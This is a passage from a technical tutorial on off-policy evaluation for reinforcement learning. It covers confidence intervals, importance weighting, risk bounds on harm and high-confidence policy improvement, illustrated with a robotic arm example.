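Theorists rule out this behavior by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the regression's class gives another function in that class. The example violates this assumption because the function θx becomes one that equals 2γθ at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, which is not a multiple of x. Under completeness, the regression can always represent its target, so each round differs from the exact result only because of sampling noise.

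A weaker assumption, realizability, requires only that the class contain the true Q-function. The example satisfies it, with θ = 0. Adding inputs to a regression can only help realizability, but it may break completeness, because each function added to the class creates a new target that the class must also contain. A table with an entry for every state and action satisfies both assumptions, but few robot tasks are small enough for such a table.

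### One ratio per state and action

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) reweight visits to states instead of whole episodes. For each state and action, let ω(s, a) be the number of times per episode that the new controller would be there, divided by the number of times per episode that it occurs in the log. With discounting, a visit by the new controller at step t counts γᵗ⁻¹ times. For m logged episodes, the estimate of J(π) is

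(1/m) Σᵢ ω(sᵢ, aᵢ) rᵢ, summed over all logged transitions.

The three-state arm has the following ratios.

| State and action | Visits per episode, old controller | Visits per episode, new controller | Ratio ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bin, grip | 1.460 | 1.220 | 0.84 |
| Held, slow carry | 0.657 | 1.098 | 1.67 |
| Held, fast carry | 0.657 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the slot, release | 0.854 | 0.878 | 1.03 |

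The log contains 0.769 successful releases per episode, and multiplying by 1.03 gives the correct 0.790. No state-distribution ratio exceeds 1.67, but the importance weight of an episode doubles with every slow carry, so an episode with three slow carries has a weight of 8.

Liu and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which an agent moves around a circle with an odd number of positions. If the old policy steps clockwise 80 percent of the time and the new one 20 percent, both spend equal time at every position. The states therefore need no reweighting, and each step's weight is its action ratio, 4 or 1/4. The expected square of that weight is 3.25. For the product of the weights over 100 steps, the expected square would be 3.25¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

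At each step, the ratio for a state and action is the average of the product weights over all the logged histories that lead there. Averaging can't increase variance, but the reduction depends on how much of the past can be inferred from the state. If the seven-joint arm follows a planned path and corrects its deviations, both controllers keep it in similar positions, and the ratios stay moderate. If small offsets in the commands accumulate in the joint angles, the positions diverge and the ratios grow. If each state can be reached by only one history, averaging changes nothing.

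### Estimating the ratio

The engineer has never run the new controller, so she can't count its visits to each state. But its departures from any state must equal its arrivals there plus the episodes that start there. In the example, the log has 0.657 slow carries per episode, and 80 percent of them reach the slot. Weighting those that reach it by 1.67 gives 0.878 arrivals. Weighting the 0.854 logged releases by 1.03 gives 0.878 departures.

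With continuous states, two logged transitions almost never end in exactly the same state, so she can't check the balance state by state. She can check it with test functions f instead. For the correct ratio and a large log, the imbalance

E₀[f(s₁, a₁)] + (1/m) Σᵢ ω(sᵢ, aᵢ) [ γ f(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − f(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

is close to zero for every f. Here E₀ is the average over initial states and the new controller's actions, π chooses a′ᵢ, and f is zero after the end of an episode. The estimation is therefore a minimax problem, in which one searches for the ω whose largest imbalance over a class of test functions is smallest. Liu and colleagues solve the inner maximization with a formula when the test functions come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of smooth functions built from a measure of similarity between points. With neural networks, the problem resembles the training of a generative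 adversarial network, in which one network looks for faults in another's output.

If the test function f is the true Q-function, then by the Bellman equation its expected imbalance equals J(π) minus the estimate. So if the class of test functions contains the true Q-function, the largest imbalance over the class bounds the estimate's error, apart from sampling noise. This approach therefore also needs an assumption about Q-functions, although it never fits one.

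Liu and colleagues estimate only the state ratio and multiply it by the action ratio, which requires the old policy's action probabilities. The later DICE (distribution correction estimation) estimators learn the combined ratio and can work without those probabilities.

The method generally beat weighted importance sampling on a pendulum, a traffic simulator and a taxi gridworld with 2,000 states. On the taxi and pendulum tasks, its estimates improved or held steady as episodes became longer, while the importance sampling estimates got worse. The two taxi policies were fairly similar, since one came from 1,000 rounds of training and the other was a mixture of that policy and its version after 950 rounds. The method returns a single number without an error probability.

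### Keeping every Q-function that fits

In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) compute an interval for a policy's performance from all the Q-functions that are compatible with the logged data. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest performance these Q-functions imply.

They need a measure of how badly a candidate q violates the Bellman equation. For transition i, the residual is

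Rᵢ = rᵢ + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′ᵢ) q(s′ᵢ, a′) − q(sᵢ, aᵢ).

For the true Q-function, the residual averages zero at each state and action, but individual residuals vary because outcomes are random. For instance, a release over the slot has a true value of 0.9 but earns a reward of either 0 or 1. Minimizing the average squared residual would penalize this randomness as well as error, and could favor a wrong function. Multiplying two independent residuals from the same state and action would avoid penalizing randomness, but a robot's log rarely contains such pairs.

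Their kernel Bellman loss multiplies residuals from similar states and actions instead:

L(q) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ K(i, j) Rⱼ.

In this formula, n is the number of transitions, and K(i, j) is near 1 when transitions i and j start from similar states and actions and near 0 when they don't. Independent noise in two residuals averages out, but a systematic error accumulates because it has the same sign in nearby transitions.

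The method then builds the interval in three steps. First, it uses a concentration inequality to find a threshold λ that the loss of the true Q-function exceeds with probability at most δ. Second, from a chosen class of functions, it keeps those whose loss is at most λ. Third, it takes the lowest and highest average initial values among those functions as the ends of the interval, and widens the interval slightly if it computed the averages by sampling. If the class contains the true Q-function, then with the stated probability that function is kept and the interval contains its value, J(π). This guarantee holds for any log size. The class consists of functions in an RKHS whose norm, a measure of size and roughness, is below a chosen limit, so each end of the interval is the solution of a convex optimization problem.

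With the kernel at most 1 and rewards at most r_max in size, the threshold is roughly

λ ≈ (8 r_max² / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2/δ) / n ).

The method can need a very large dataset before its lower bound is informative. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the threshold falls below 1 only after about 31 million transitions. The function class always contains the zero function, whose residuals equal the rewards, so its loss is at most 1. Until the threshold falls below 1, the method can't exclude this function, and the lower bound is no higher than 0, which is already known because rewards are nonnegative.

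In 2021, Feng and colleagues proved a sharper inequality that makes the threshold for the loss shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With the same worst-case constant, about 9,600 transitions are enough to exclude the zero function. They also rewrote the problem in terms of the ratio ω. Any choice of ω gives a valid interval around the reweighted rewards, and a poor choice only makes it wider, so an approximate search for ω preserves the guarantee.

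The assumption about the log is unusually weak. Each reward and next state must come from the same unchanging dynamics, given the state, the action and the past, but the actions can be chosen in any way, even by a human operator whose habits change from day to day. Each transition within an episode counts separately, so n is the number of transitions, not episodes. If the log is repetitive, however, the interval can stay wide however large n is.

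### What the experiments compare

Feng and colleagues tested the 2020 method on a pendulum and on a puck that has to climb the side of a valley. They compared their lower bound, computed from 1,000 transitions, with the capped importance sampling bound, which stayed close to zero even with up to 2,000 episodes. They attribute this to the long horizon and the small overlap between the policies, but the cap is another likely reason. For the tests that varied the number of episodes and δ, they report a cap of 10⁻⁵, and the bound could not have exceeded that value on any log. If the minus sign is a misprint and the cap was 10⁵, the range term alone would have lowered the bound by about 350 at 2,000 episodes. The comparison therefore shows little about how the capped bound would perform with a well-chosen cap.

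They also found that the interval narrowed when they described the Q-function with fewer features. A smaller class of functions contains fewer that fit the log, but as they point out, it's also more likely to leave out the true Q-function. A narrow interval may therefore reflect a strong assumption rather than a lot of evidence.

The 2021 tests covered a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a simulator of diabetes treatment, with δ = 0.1 and 50 trials for each comparison. The new intervals contained the true value every time. On the pendulum, they almost never missed it even for much larger δ, so they were wider than necessary. Bootstrapped FQE gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true value far more often than the 10 percent that δ allowed, and in one task they missed it in every trial. Feng and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but a bias shared by all the fitted Q-functions,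 like the speed-blind model's, could explain the misses.

### CoinDICE and minimax intervals

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds an interval from a DICE estimator and generalized empirical likelihood. It lets the weight of each logged transition differ from 1/n, within a limit set by δ, and computes the lowest and highest performance that such changes can produce. The paper analyzes the interval's asymptotic coverage, meaning its error rate as the log grows, and adds a finite-sample bound. Feng and colleagues classify the interval as asymptotic and note that it assumes independent transitions. In practice, it is best treated as approximate.

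Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, start from a formula that combines a candidate Q-function with a candidate ratio:

M(q, ω) = E₀[q(s₁, a₁)] + (1/m) Σᵢ ω(sᵢ, aᵢ) [ rᵢ + γ q(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ].

This is the doubly robust idea with one ratio per transition instead of a product of ratios. With an infinitely large log, M equals J(π) if either q or ω is correct.

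Suppose the class of Q-functions contains the true one. Then, for any ω, the lowest and highest values of M over the class enclose J(π), and the user can choose ω to make each bound as tight as possible. If only the class of ratios contains the true one, the same two numbers still enclose J(π), but the upper bound becomes the lower bound and vice versa. The interval is valid in both cases, which is an advantage when the engineer trusts one class more than the other. But the method does not account for sampling error, so it attaches no probability δ to its intervals.

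| Method | Assumption about the function class | Guarantee for a finite log |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped FQE | Contains the true Q-function; usually also Bellman complete | Approximate |
| Feng and colleagues, 2020 | Contains the true Q-function | Finite-sample |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Contains the true Q-function | Finite-sample, with dependent transitions allowed |
| *CoinDICE* | Features can represent the Q-function and the ratio | Approximate in practice; assumes independent transitions |
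| Jiang and Huang | Contains either the true Q-function or the true ratio | None, since it ignores sampling error |

### When good features are not enough

Even with varied data and a function class that contains the true Q-function, an accurate estimate can in some problems require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, whatever the algorithm. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* Their result holds even when the Q-function of every policy is a linear function of known features and the log covers all directions of the feature space well.

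A simplified version of their construction has four features. At each step, the log contains four states, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. A fifth state, which never appears as a starting point in the log, has all four features equal to 1/2. The new controller moves from every logged state to the fifth state of the next step. If the four logged states at a step have the same value v, the fifth has a value of 4 × v/2 = 2v, because values are linear in the features. The value therefore doubles with each step back from the end.

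Suppose the logged rewards are zero until the last step, where they are +1 or −1 with an average of μ. Over 20 steps, the value at the start, J(π), is 2¹⁹μ, so it is 0 if μ is 0 and 1 if μ is 0.0000019. To distinguish these two cases, the engineer would need about 1/μ² rewards from the last step, or roughly 270 billion. With ten more steps, the engineer would need about a million times as many.

The log covers the features evenly, but no logged transition starts in the states where the new controller spends nearly all its time. Only the linear formula connects those states to the data, and the formula magnifies every error. Bellman completeness would rule out this example, because for most guesses of the four values, the Bellman equation gives the fifth state a value other than half their sum.

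### Measuring coverage

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask what kind of data coverage is enough when the Q-function is linear in the features and nothing guarantees completeness. They study LSTDQ, an algorithm that solves for the coefficients in one step instead of repeating a regression. With φ for the feature vector, it estimates

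A = E[ φ(s, a) (φ(s, a) − γ φ(s′, a′))ᵀ ] and b = E[ φ(s, a) r ]

from the log and solves Aθ = b. Their coverage parameter is

C = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀,

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start of an episode and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log. For n independent transitions, with n large enough, the error is at most of order

(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( C ln(1/δ) / n ),

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. V_max is the largest possible return.

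The example with θx shows what C measures. When the log has only transitions out of the first state, FQE diverges, but A is 1 − 2γ = −0.98 and LSTDQ correctly returns θ = 0. This result depends on the assumption that the second state is worth exactly twice the first. At p = 0.245, A is zero and the equation has no unique solution. At p = 0.25, A is close to zero, so any noise in the rewards has a large effect on θ. C is then about 5,700 times its value for complete episodes (p = 1), and the same accuracy takes proportionally more transitions. A log with fewer transitions from the second state can therefore be more useful than one with more.

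Earlier analyses often measured coverage by the smallest singular value of A. Amortila and colleagues object that this value changes when someone rescales the features, for example by recording x in millimeters instead of centimeters. C is unaffected by rescaling and, under Bellman completeness, reduces to the standard measure for linear methods, which depends on whether the new controller's average feature vector is well represented in the log. In the doubling example, C grows about fourfold with each step, in line with the exponential lower bound.

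This analysis shows which logs are informative, but it doesn't give the engineer a bound to report. The theorem omits constant factors, assumes realizability, and holds only above a sample size that depends on the problem.

### An interval that depends on an unchecked assumption

The engineer can't drop the assumption that the true Q-function belongs to the chosen function class. Feng and colleagues prove that without an assumption of this kind, the interval is infinitely wide unless the log covers practically every possible initial state. She also can't confirm the assumption from the log, because many functions produce exactly the same residuals there as the true Q-function and differ from it elsewhere. Any useful class must exclude some of these functions, and she can't tell from the log whether the true one is among those excluded.

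She can sometimes refute it. If no function in the class has a loss below the threshold, she can reject the class, and the probability of rejecting a correct class this way is at most δ. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of reinforcement learning theory, notes that Bellman completeness is rarely checkable in practice and suggests fitting value functions and checking whether their residuals on held-out data grow with the horizon. Both tests can expose a bad class where the log has data. In the doubling example, two Q-functions would pass both tests, one giving J(π) = 0 and the other J(π) = 1.

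Suppose the log supports a value of 0.90 for parts near the edge of the bin, and the new controller will start with parts 5 centimeters beyond any in the log. Ignoring sampling error, the lower end of the interval is 0.85 if the class allows the value to change by at most 0.01 per centimeter, and 0.70 if it allows 0.04. The log and δ are the same in both cases, so whether the bound is above the old controller's 0.80 depends on how smoothly the engineer assumes the success rate varies.

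So δ covers only the randomness of the log. A 95 percent interval of this type is wrong at most 5 percent of the time if the true Q-function is in the class, but may be wrong every time otherwise. A deployment rule based on it is therefore closer to semi-safe than to safe, even though its guarantee holds for any sample size. If the log lacks some of the new controller's actions, their estimated values depend on the function class and can make the interval too optimistic, whereas missing actions don't have this effect on importance sampling's lower bound.

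She can at least report how much the result depends on the assumption. Feng and colleagues compute the interval for several smoothness settings and keep the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. She could also loosen the smoothness limit until the lower end drops to 0.80, and report that limit. Someone who knows the gripper and the parts can then judge whether a success rate could change that abruptly, which is a more concrete question than whether a neural network can represent the true Q-function.

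## Bounding the risk of harm instead of the average return

All the bounds so far concern the average return, and a controller can raise that average while doing more damage. Suppose a new controller places 90 percent of the parts, up from the old one's 80 percent, but swings the gripper quickly past a fixture in half of its episodes, up from 1 percent. If a fast pass hits the fixture 4 percent of the time and a slow pass never does, the new controller collides in 2 percent of episodes and the old one in 0.04 percent. Over 2,000 parts, that means about 40 collisions instead of about one, yet a lower bound on the new controller's success rate could easily be above the old one's 80 percent.

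It is usually better to record harm as a separate cost than to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. With a penalty, the new controller would score below the old one only if a collision counted as more than five missed parts, and the engineer cannot learn the right number from the log. A large penalty also stretches the range of returns. If a collision counts as 1,000 missed parts, placing a part adds less than 0.001 to the rescaled return, and few bounds are tight enough to detect a difference that small.

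### Measures of harm

A constrained MDP adds a cost function and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. A policy is acceptable if its expected total cost per episode is at most d. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) assigns a cost of 1 and ends the episode when the system violates a safety requirement. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of a violation.

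Discounting weakens this limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a limit of 0.1 percent could permit collisions in 0.27 percent of episodes. γ = 1 is therefore the natural choice for safety costs.

Many small losses and a few large ones can also have the same expected cost. A controller that jams once in 10 episodes and stops the line for 2 minutes each time causes an average of 0.2 minutes of downtime per episode, and so does one that collides once in 1,000 episodes and stops the line for 200 minutes.

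| Measure of downtime per episode | Frequent jams | Rare collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, in minutes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a collision | 0 | 0.1% |
| Variance | 0.36 | 40 |
| 95th percentile, in minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5 percent, in minutes | 2 | 4 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1 percent, in minutes | 2 | 200 |

The 95th percentile, a quantile that financial writers call value at risk, is zero for the controller with rare collisions because its collisions all fall within the worst 5 percent of episodes, which the percentile excludes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5 or 0.1 percent. It includes the collisions, though at 5 percent it averages them with many harmless episodes. Collisions raise the variance too, but so would episodes that went unusually well.

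### An upper bound on cost

Let Z be an episode's total cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof that weighting corrects the average return applies equally to Z, so E_b[wZ] is the new controller's expected cost. Safety now requires an upper bound, a number U(D) with

Pr( U(D) ≥ E_π[Z] ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The learned value functions from the previous section can also estimate cost, but their errors matter more for cost than for return. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) identify biased estimates of cumulative cost as one reason why off-policy algorithms violate their safety constraints.

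Capping the weights gives no valid upper bound, as the mountain-car log showed, and when the bound is on harm, the error makes the new controller look safer than it is. In the fixture example, an episode with a fast pass has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. Episodes with a fast pass that ends in a collision make up 0.04 percent of the log, so the average of wZ is 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02, the correct collision rate. A cap of 5 removes most of the weight from these collision episodes, and the average falls to 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. As the log grows, an upper bound on the capped average settles at 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

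The repair is the mirroring trick, applied to cost: compute a capped lower bound L on the expected value of w(1 − Z), the weighted absence of harm, and report 1 − L. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, put this more generally. Because the expected weight is 1, any constant ξ satisfies

E_b[wX] = E_b[w(X − ξ)] + ξ.

If ξ is the largest value X can take, w(X − ξ) is never positive, so its long tail is on the negative side. Truncating that tail cannot lower the mean, so an upper bound on the truncated mean is also an upper bound on the true mean. The repaired bound counts episodes with actions the old controller never tried at the full cost ξ, while plain weighting counts them at zero.

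The repaired bound needs far more data when harm is rare. Almost every episode has 1 − Z = 1, so w(1 − Z) varies about as much as the weight w. With 2,000 episodes of the fixture example, the capped empirical Bernstein bound puts the collision rate below roughly 50 percent, whether the cap is 1 or 50. Showing that the rate is below 3 percent would take about 1.8 million episodes with a cap of 50.

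Because no weight in this example exceeds 50, the engineer could instead apply the uncapped inequality to wZ, which requires only about 150,000 episodes. This becomes impractical in longer tasks because the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Researchers outside robotics also use upper bounds on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) bounds the expected harmfulness of a language model's responses and withholds the model if the bound is too high.

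### From variance to the whole distribution

For measures other than an average, weighting the returns isn't enough. Over 100 steps, the seven-joint arm's weighted returns have a variance of about 880, while the returns themselves, which are 0 or 1 with an 80 percent success rate, have a variance of 0.16. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas therefore use the identity

Var_π(G) = E_b[wG²] − (E_b[wG])².

The method estimates the squared term by splitting the logged data in half and multiplying the averages of the two halves. Squaring a single average would square some of the weights, which would then no longer correct the distribution. To bound the variance from above, the method combines an upper bound on the first expected value with a lower bound on the second. In 100 trials on each of three simulated tasks, these intervals were conservative. Bootstrap intervals were tighter but had no guarantee.

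*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the whole distribution of returns, from which all the measures can be computed without a separate derivation for each. The method, UnO, has four steps.

1. For any level ν, estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at most ν by F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ, summed over the episodes with Gᵢ ≤ ν. This is an ordinary weighted average, so it is unbiased.
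2. Choose a few levels, called key points, and compute a confidence interval for the probability at each one. The error probabilities of these intervals must add up to at most δ.
3. Join the intervals into a band. The probability can't fall as ν rises, so a lower limit at one key point also applies at every higher level, and an upper limit also applies at every lower one.
4. For any measure, find the lowest and highest values among all the distributions that fit inside the band.

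The intervals in step 2 need both a lower and an upper limit, and the upper limit relies on the same repair as the bound on cost. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem behind Anderson's bound would give a band directly if every episode had equal weight.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intervals show that between 1 and 5 percent of episodes have a return of at most 0.2 and between 10 and 20 percent have a return of at most 0.6. In the worst distribution that fits these intervals, 5 percent of episodes return 0, another 15 percent return just over 0.2, and the rest return just over 0.6. In the best, 1 percent return 0.2, 9 percent return 0.6, and the rest return 1. These two distributions give the following bounds.

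| Measure | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 10th percentile | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the worst 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.56 |

All six numbers are simultaneously correct with probability 1 − δ, because each is correct whenever the band is. An engineer who checks four measures separately would have to divide δ among them.

With more key points, the band follows the distribution more closely, but each point gets a smaller share of δ and therefore a wider interval. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* uses about log n key points for n episodes, or eight for 2,000, and sets aside 5 percent of the logged data to choose their positions and shares of δ. Someone interested only in CVaR can concentrate the key points among the low returns. For a single yes-or-no event such as a collision, the band reduces to a bound on one probability, and UnO has no advantage over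 the direct upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO with δ = 0.05 on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a gridworld where the agent couldn't observe the full state. The estimates of the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR were accurate. The exact bound on the mean was competitive with the capped bound designed for the mean, and the exact bound on the variance often needed only a tenth as much data as the earlier one. Bounds on the variance and CVaR tightened more slowly than those on the median because they depend on the tails. Bootstrapping gave much tighter intervals for every measure, but without a guarantee.

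The conditions in these tests favor weighting. In all three, the old policy was a mixture of the new policy and random choice, with the new policy making up at least half. This kept every action ratio at or below 2, whereas a robot's ratios may have no limit. Each comparison also used only 30 trials, too few to confirm that the bootstrap's error rate stays below 5 percent. Even with no errors in 30 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate would be 9.5 percent.

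A second line of work bounds the largest error ε in the estimated distribution of returns and uses it to bound the error of each risk measure. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that a risk measure's error is at most ε times a known constant, which describes how strongly the measure reacts to changes in the distribution. For returns with range R, the constant for the mean is R. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the constant for CVaR as R divided by the tail fraction, so the error limit is 20 times as large as for the mean when CVaR covers the worst 5 percent of returns, and 1,000 times as large when it covers the worst 0.1 percent. The paper also proves that no method can achieve a better rate for CVaR in general.

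UnO can allow for a changed environment if the engineer knows a limit on how far any probability in the distribution may have shifted. It widens the band by that amount on both sides. When harm is rare, even a small allowance can make up most of the upper bound. For example, if gearbox wear might have changed the collision rate by up to one percentage point, the upper bound on that rate can never fall below 1 percent.

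### An interval for a single episode

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the outcome of the next episode rather than for the average. Suppose the new controller takes 8 seconds per part on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second and roughly normal variation. As the log grows, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average shrinks toward 8 seconds, but a 95 percent prediction interval for the next part stays at about 6 to 10 seconds because individual episodes vary that much.

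*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) constructs such an interval for a policy that has never run. The method fits a model on one part of the log and uses the rest for calibration. Each calibration episode is scored by how far its return was from the model's prediction. The scores are weighted by how much more likely each return is under the new policy, given the starting state, and a high quantile of the weighted scores sets how far the interval extends from the prediction. The future episode also gets a share of the total weight, with an infinite score, to allow for an outcome worse than any in the log.

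With the correct weights, the interval contains the next episode's return with probability at least 1 − α, for any log size and any distribution of returns. Foffano and colleagues call it an interval for the policy's value, but their proof covers the return of one new episode. In practice they estimate the weights, which lowers the guaranteed probability by half the average absolute error in the weights. They found that earlier methods centered the interval on the old policy's returns, which made it unnecessarily long when the two policies differed. Computing separate quantiles for the two ends fixes this, and in tests on an inventory problem it gave shorter intervals with the same guarantee.

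A prediction interval is a poor safety test for rare harm. A 95 percent interval can leave out every collision of a controller that collides in 2 percent of episodes. Covering all but 0.1 percent of outcomes requires at least 999 calibration episodes even without weighting, because with fewer the quantile is infinite and the interval excludes nothing. With 2,000 weighted episodes, an outcome with a weight of just over 2 receives more than 0.1 percent of the total weight, so the interval can't exclude it.

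The guarantee also holds only on average over logs and future episodes. With 100 unweighted calibration episodes, the coverage from a particular log varies by about 2 percentage points around 95%. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) adds a guarantee for the log at hand, but only for one-step decisions. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) introduced the conformal approach for that setting. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) extended it to sequences of discrete actions, but not to continuous joint commands, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) covers tasks that never end.

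### How many episodes a rare event requires

Suppose the engineer can run the new controller and wants 95 percent confidence that it collides in fewer than 0.1 percent of episodes. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the probability of n episodes without a collision would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 collision-free episodes are enough. In general, after n episodes without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n. If she allows one collision, she needs about 4,740 episodes.

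A controller that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. A controller with a true collision rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a collision. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the chance is 74 percent.

The number of logged samples needed is roughly 3,000 times the expected squared weight, which makes the effective sample size 3,000. The following numbers use the earlier assumptions about the seven-joint arm.

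| Steps | Expected squared weight | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1 | about 12,000 |
| 100 | about 1,100 | about 3.3 million |
| 520 | about 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |

These figures are optimistic. The repaired upper bound is computed from the average of w(1 − Z), which equals the average weight when the log contains no collisions. That average must be within 0.001 of its expected value for the bound to reach 0.1 percent. At 20 steps, this takes about 8 million episodes by the normal approximation and more than 22 million with the exact Bernstein bound. Once the two policies differ, the required data grows with the square of 1/p, where p is the rate to be certified, whereas in direct trials it grows in proportion to 1/p.

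The approximate methods, Student's t and the bootstrap, fail on a log without violations in the same way as on a log without failures. Both put the upper bound on cost at exactly zero. In the fixture example, a log of 2,000 episodes from the old controller has a 45 percent chance of containing no collisions, although the new controller would collide in 2 percent of episodes. An engineer who relied on the t-test would conclude from such a log that the new controller never collides.

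If a log contains n episodes and no collisions, the old controller's collision rate is at most 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If no importance weight can exceed M, the new controller's rate is at most 3M/n. In the fixture example, M = 50 and n = 2,000, so the bound is 7.5 percent, which is valid but far above the 0.1 percent target. Reaching that target would take 150,000 collision-free episodes. If each of ten steps allowed a probability ratio of up to 2, M would be 1,024 and the target would require about 3 million episodes. When commands are normally distributed, M is often infinite and this method gives no bound.

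### Guarantees that hold at every step

A bound on expected cost, like one on average return, doesn't apply to individual episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this limitation of its own theorem, which bounds the expected accumulated cost of every selected policy but allows individual trajectories to exceed the limit. An arm certified to hit the fixture on at most 0.1 percent of placements may still hit it ten times a day if it places 10,000 parts daily.

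Some requirements have to hold at every step. Berducci and Grosu write these as "ensure" conditions, such as keeping a cart within its track, and a single violation makes the episode a failure. They still bound the probability of such failures statistically. Statistical model checking, which they contrast with their approach, bounds this probability by running the policy itself many times.

A verified controller offers a stronger kind of guarantee. Its designers prove that from every state in a specified safe set, the controller's next action keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance within stated limits. By induction, the system never leaves the set, however many episodes it runs. No δ appears in the result, and rare events need no special treatment. But the proof depends on a model of the dynamics and on the disturbance limits, so it no longer applies if the gripper carries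 a heavier part than the model allows.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of guarantee. For example, a verified speed limit near the fixture could override the learned controller, while a statistical bound covers the arm's success rate and less serious harms. The policy under evaluation is then the learned controller plus the override, so the engineer has to compute the importance weights from the commands that reach the joints.

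## Using the bound to decide whether a new policy may be deployed

An engineer with a single controller, fixed in advance, only has to check whether its lower bound reaches the performance floor. But engineers usually find a new controller by searching through thousands of parameter settings, which also requires data from the log. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues describe a procedure for both the search and the test.

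### One candidate, one test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single policy, the candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's 1 − δ lower bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the floor. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The candidate doesn't depend on the test set, so its bound is too high with probability at most δ. A policy below the floor can pass only if its bound is too high, so the procedure returns such a policy with probability at most δ, however badly the search works. With a t-test or bootstrap bound, the same argument shows that the procedure is semi-safe.

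To avoid candidates that fail the test, the search uses the search set to predict the bound each policy would get on the test set, with the same formula used to choose the cap. A policy's score is its estimated performance if the predicted bound reaches the floor, and the predicted bound otherwise. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.

With 2,000 episodes, the engineer has 400 for the search and 1,600 for the test. Suppose the floor is 0.80 and δ is 0.05. One controller has an estimated success rate of 0.88, but its weighted returns have a variance of 1 and a cap of 5. The predicted margin is 0.095, which gives a predicted bound of 0.785. Another controller, closer to the old one, has an estimate of 0.85, a variance of 0.15 and a cap of 1.5. Its predicted bound is 0.816, so the search selects it despite its lower estimate.

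These predictions tend to be optimistic, because a search favors policies that were lucky on the search set. Thomas found in preliminary tests that candidates often failed after the search had predicted that they would pass. To reduce this overfitting, the procedure can mix each new policy π with the old policy b:

μ(a|o) = απ(a|o) + (1 − α)b(a|o), with α between 0 and 1.

If the old policy takes an action 40 percent of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it between 20 and 70 percent of the time. Mixing also limits the importance weights, since the ratio for this action lies between 0.5 and 1.75. The procedure chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It optimizes a policy on most of the trajectories, scores it on the rest, and repeats this for up to 20 splits. A small α keeps the search from finding policies much better than the old one. In the thesis, mixing sometimes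 made the results slightly worse when data was plentiful.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and the floor to the old policy's estimated performance. In the mountain-car task, no policy change passed the test based on the exact capped bound with 50 trajectories. Improvements passed with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search used mixing. With the bootstrap, about 50 were enough. With 5,000 trajectories, all three types of bound led to an optimal policy.

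The gridworld was simplified, with ten-step episodes. According to Thomas, only the bootstrap with mixing changed the policy after 50 trajectories, but every method improved it after 700. In the marketing task, 3,000 simulated visitors were enough even for the exact bound. The advertising test described earlier needed two million, but it used another company's data and evaluated one given policy with a small advantage.

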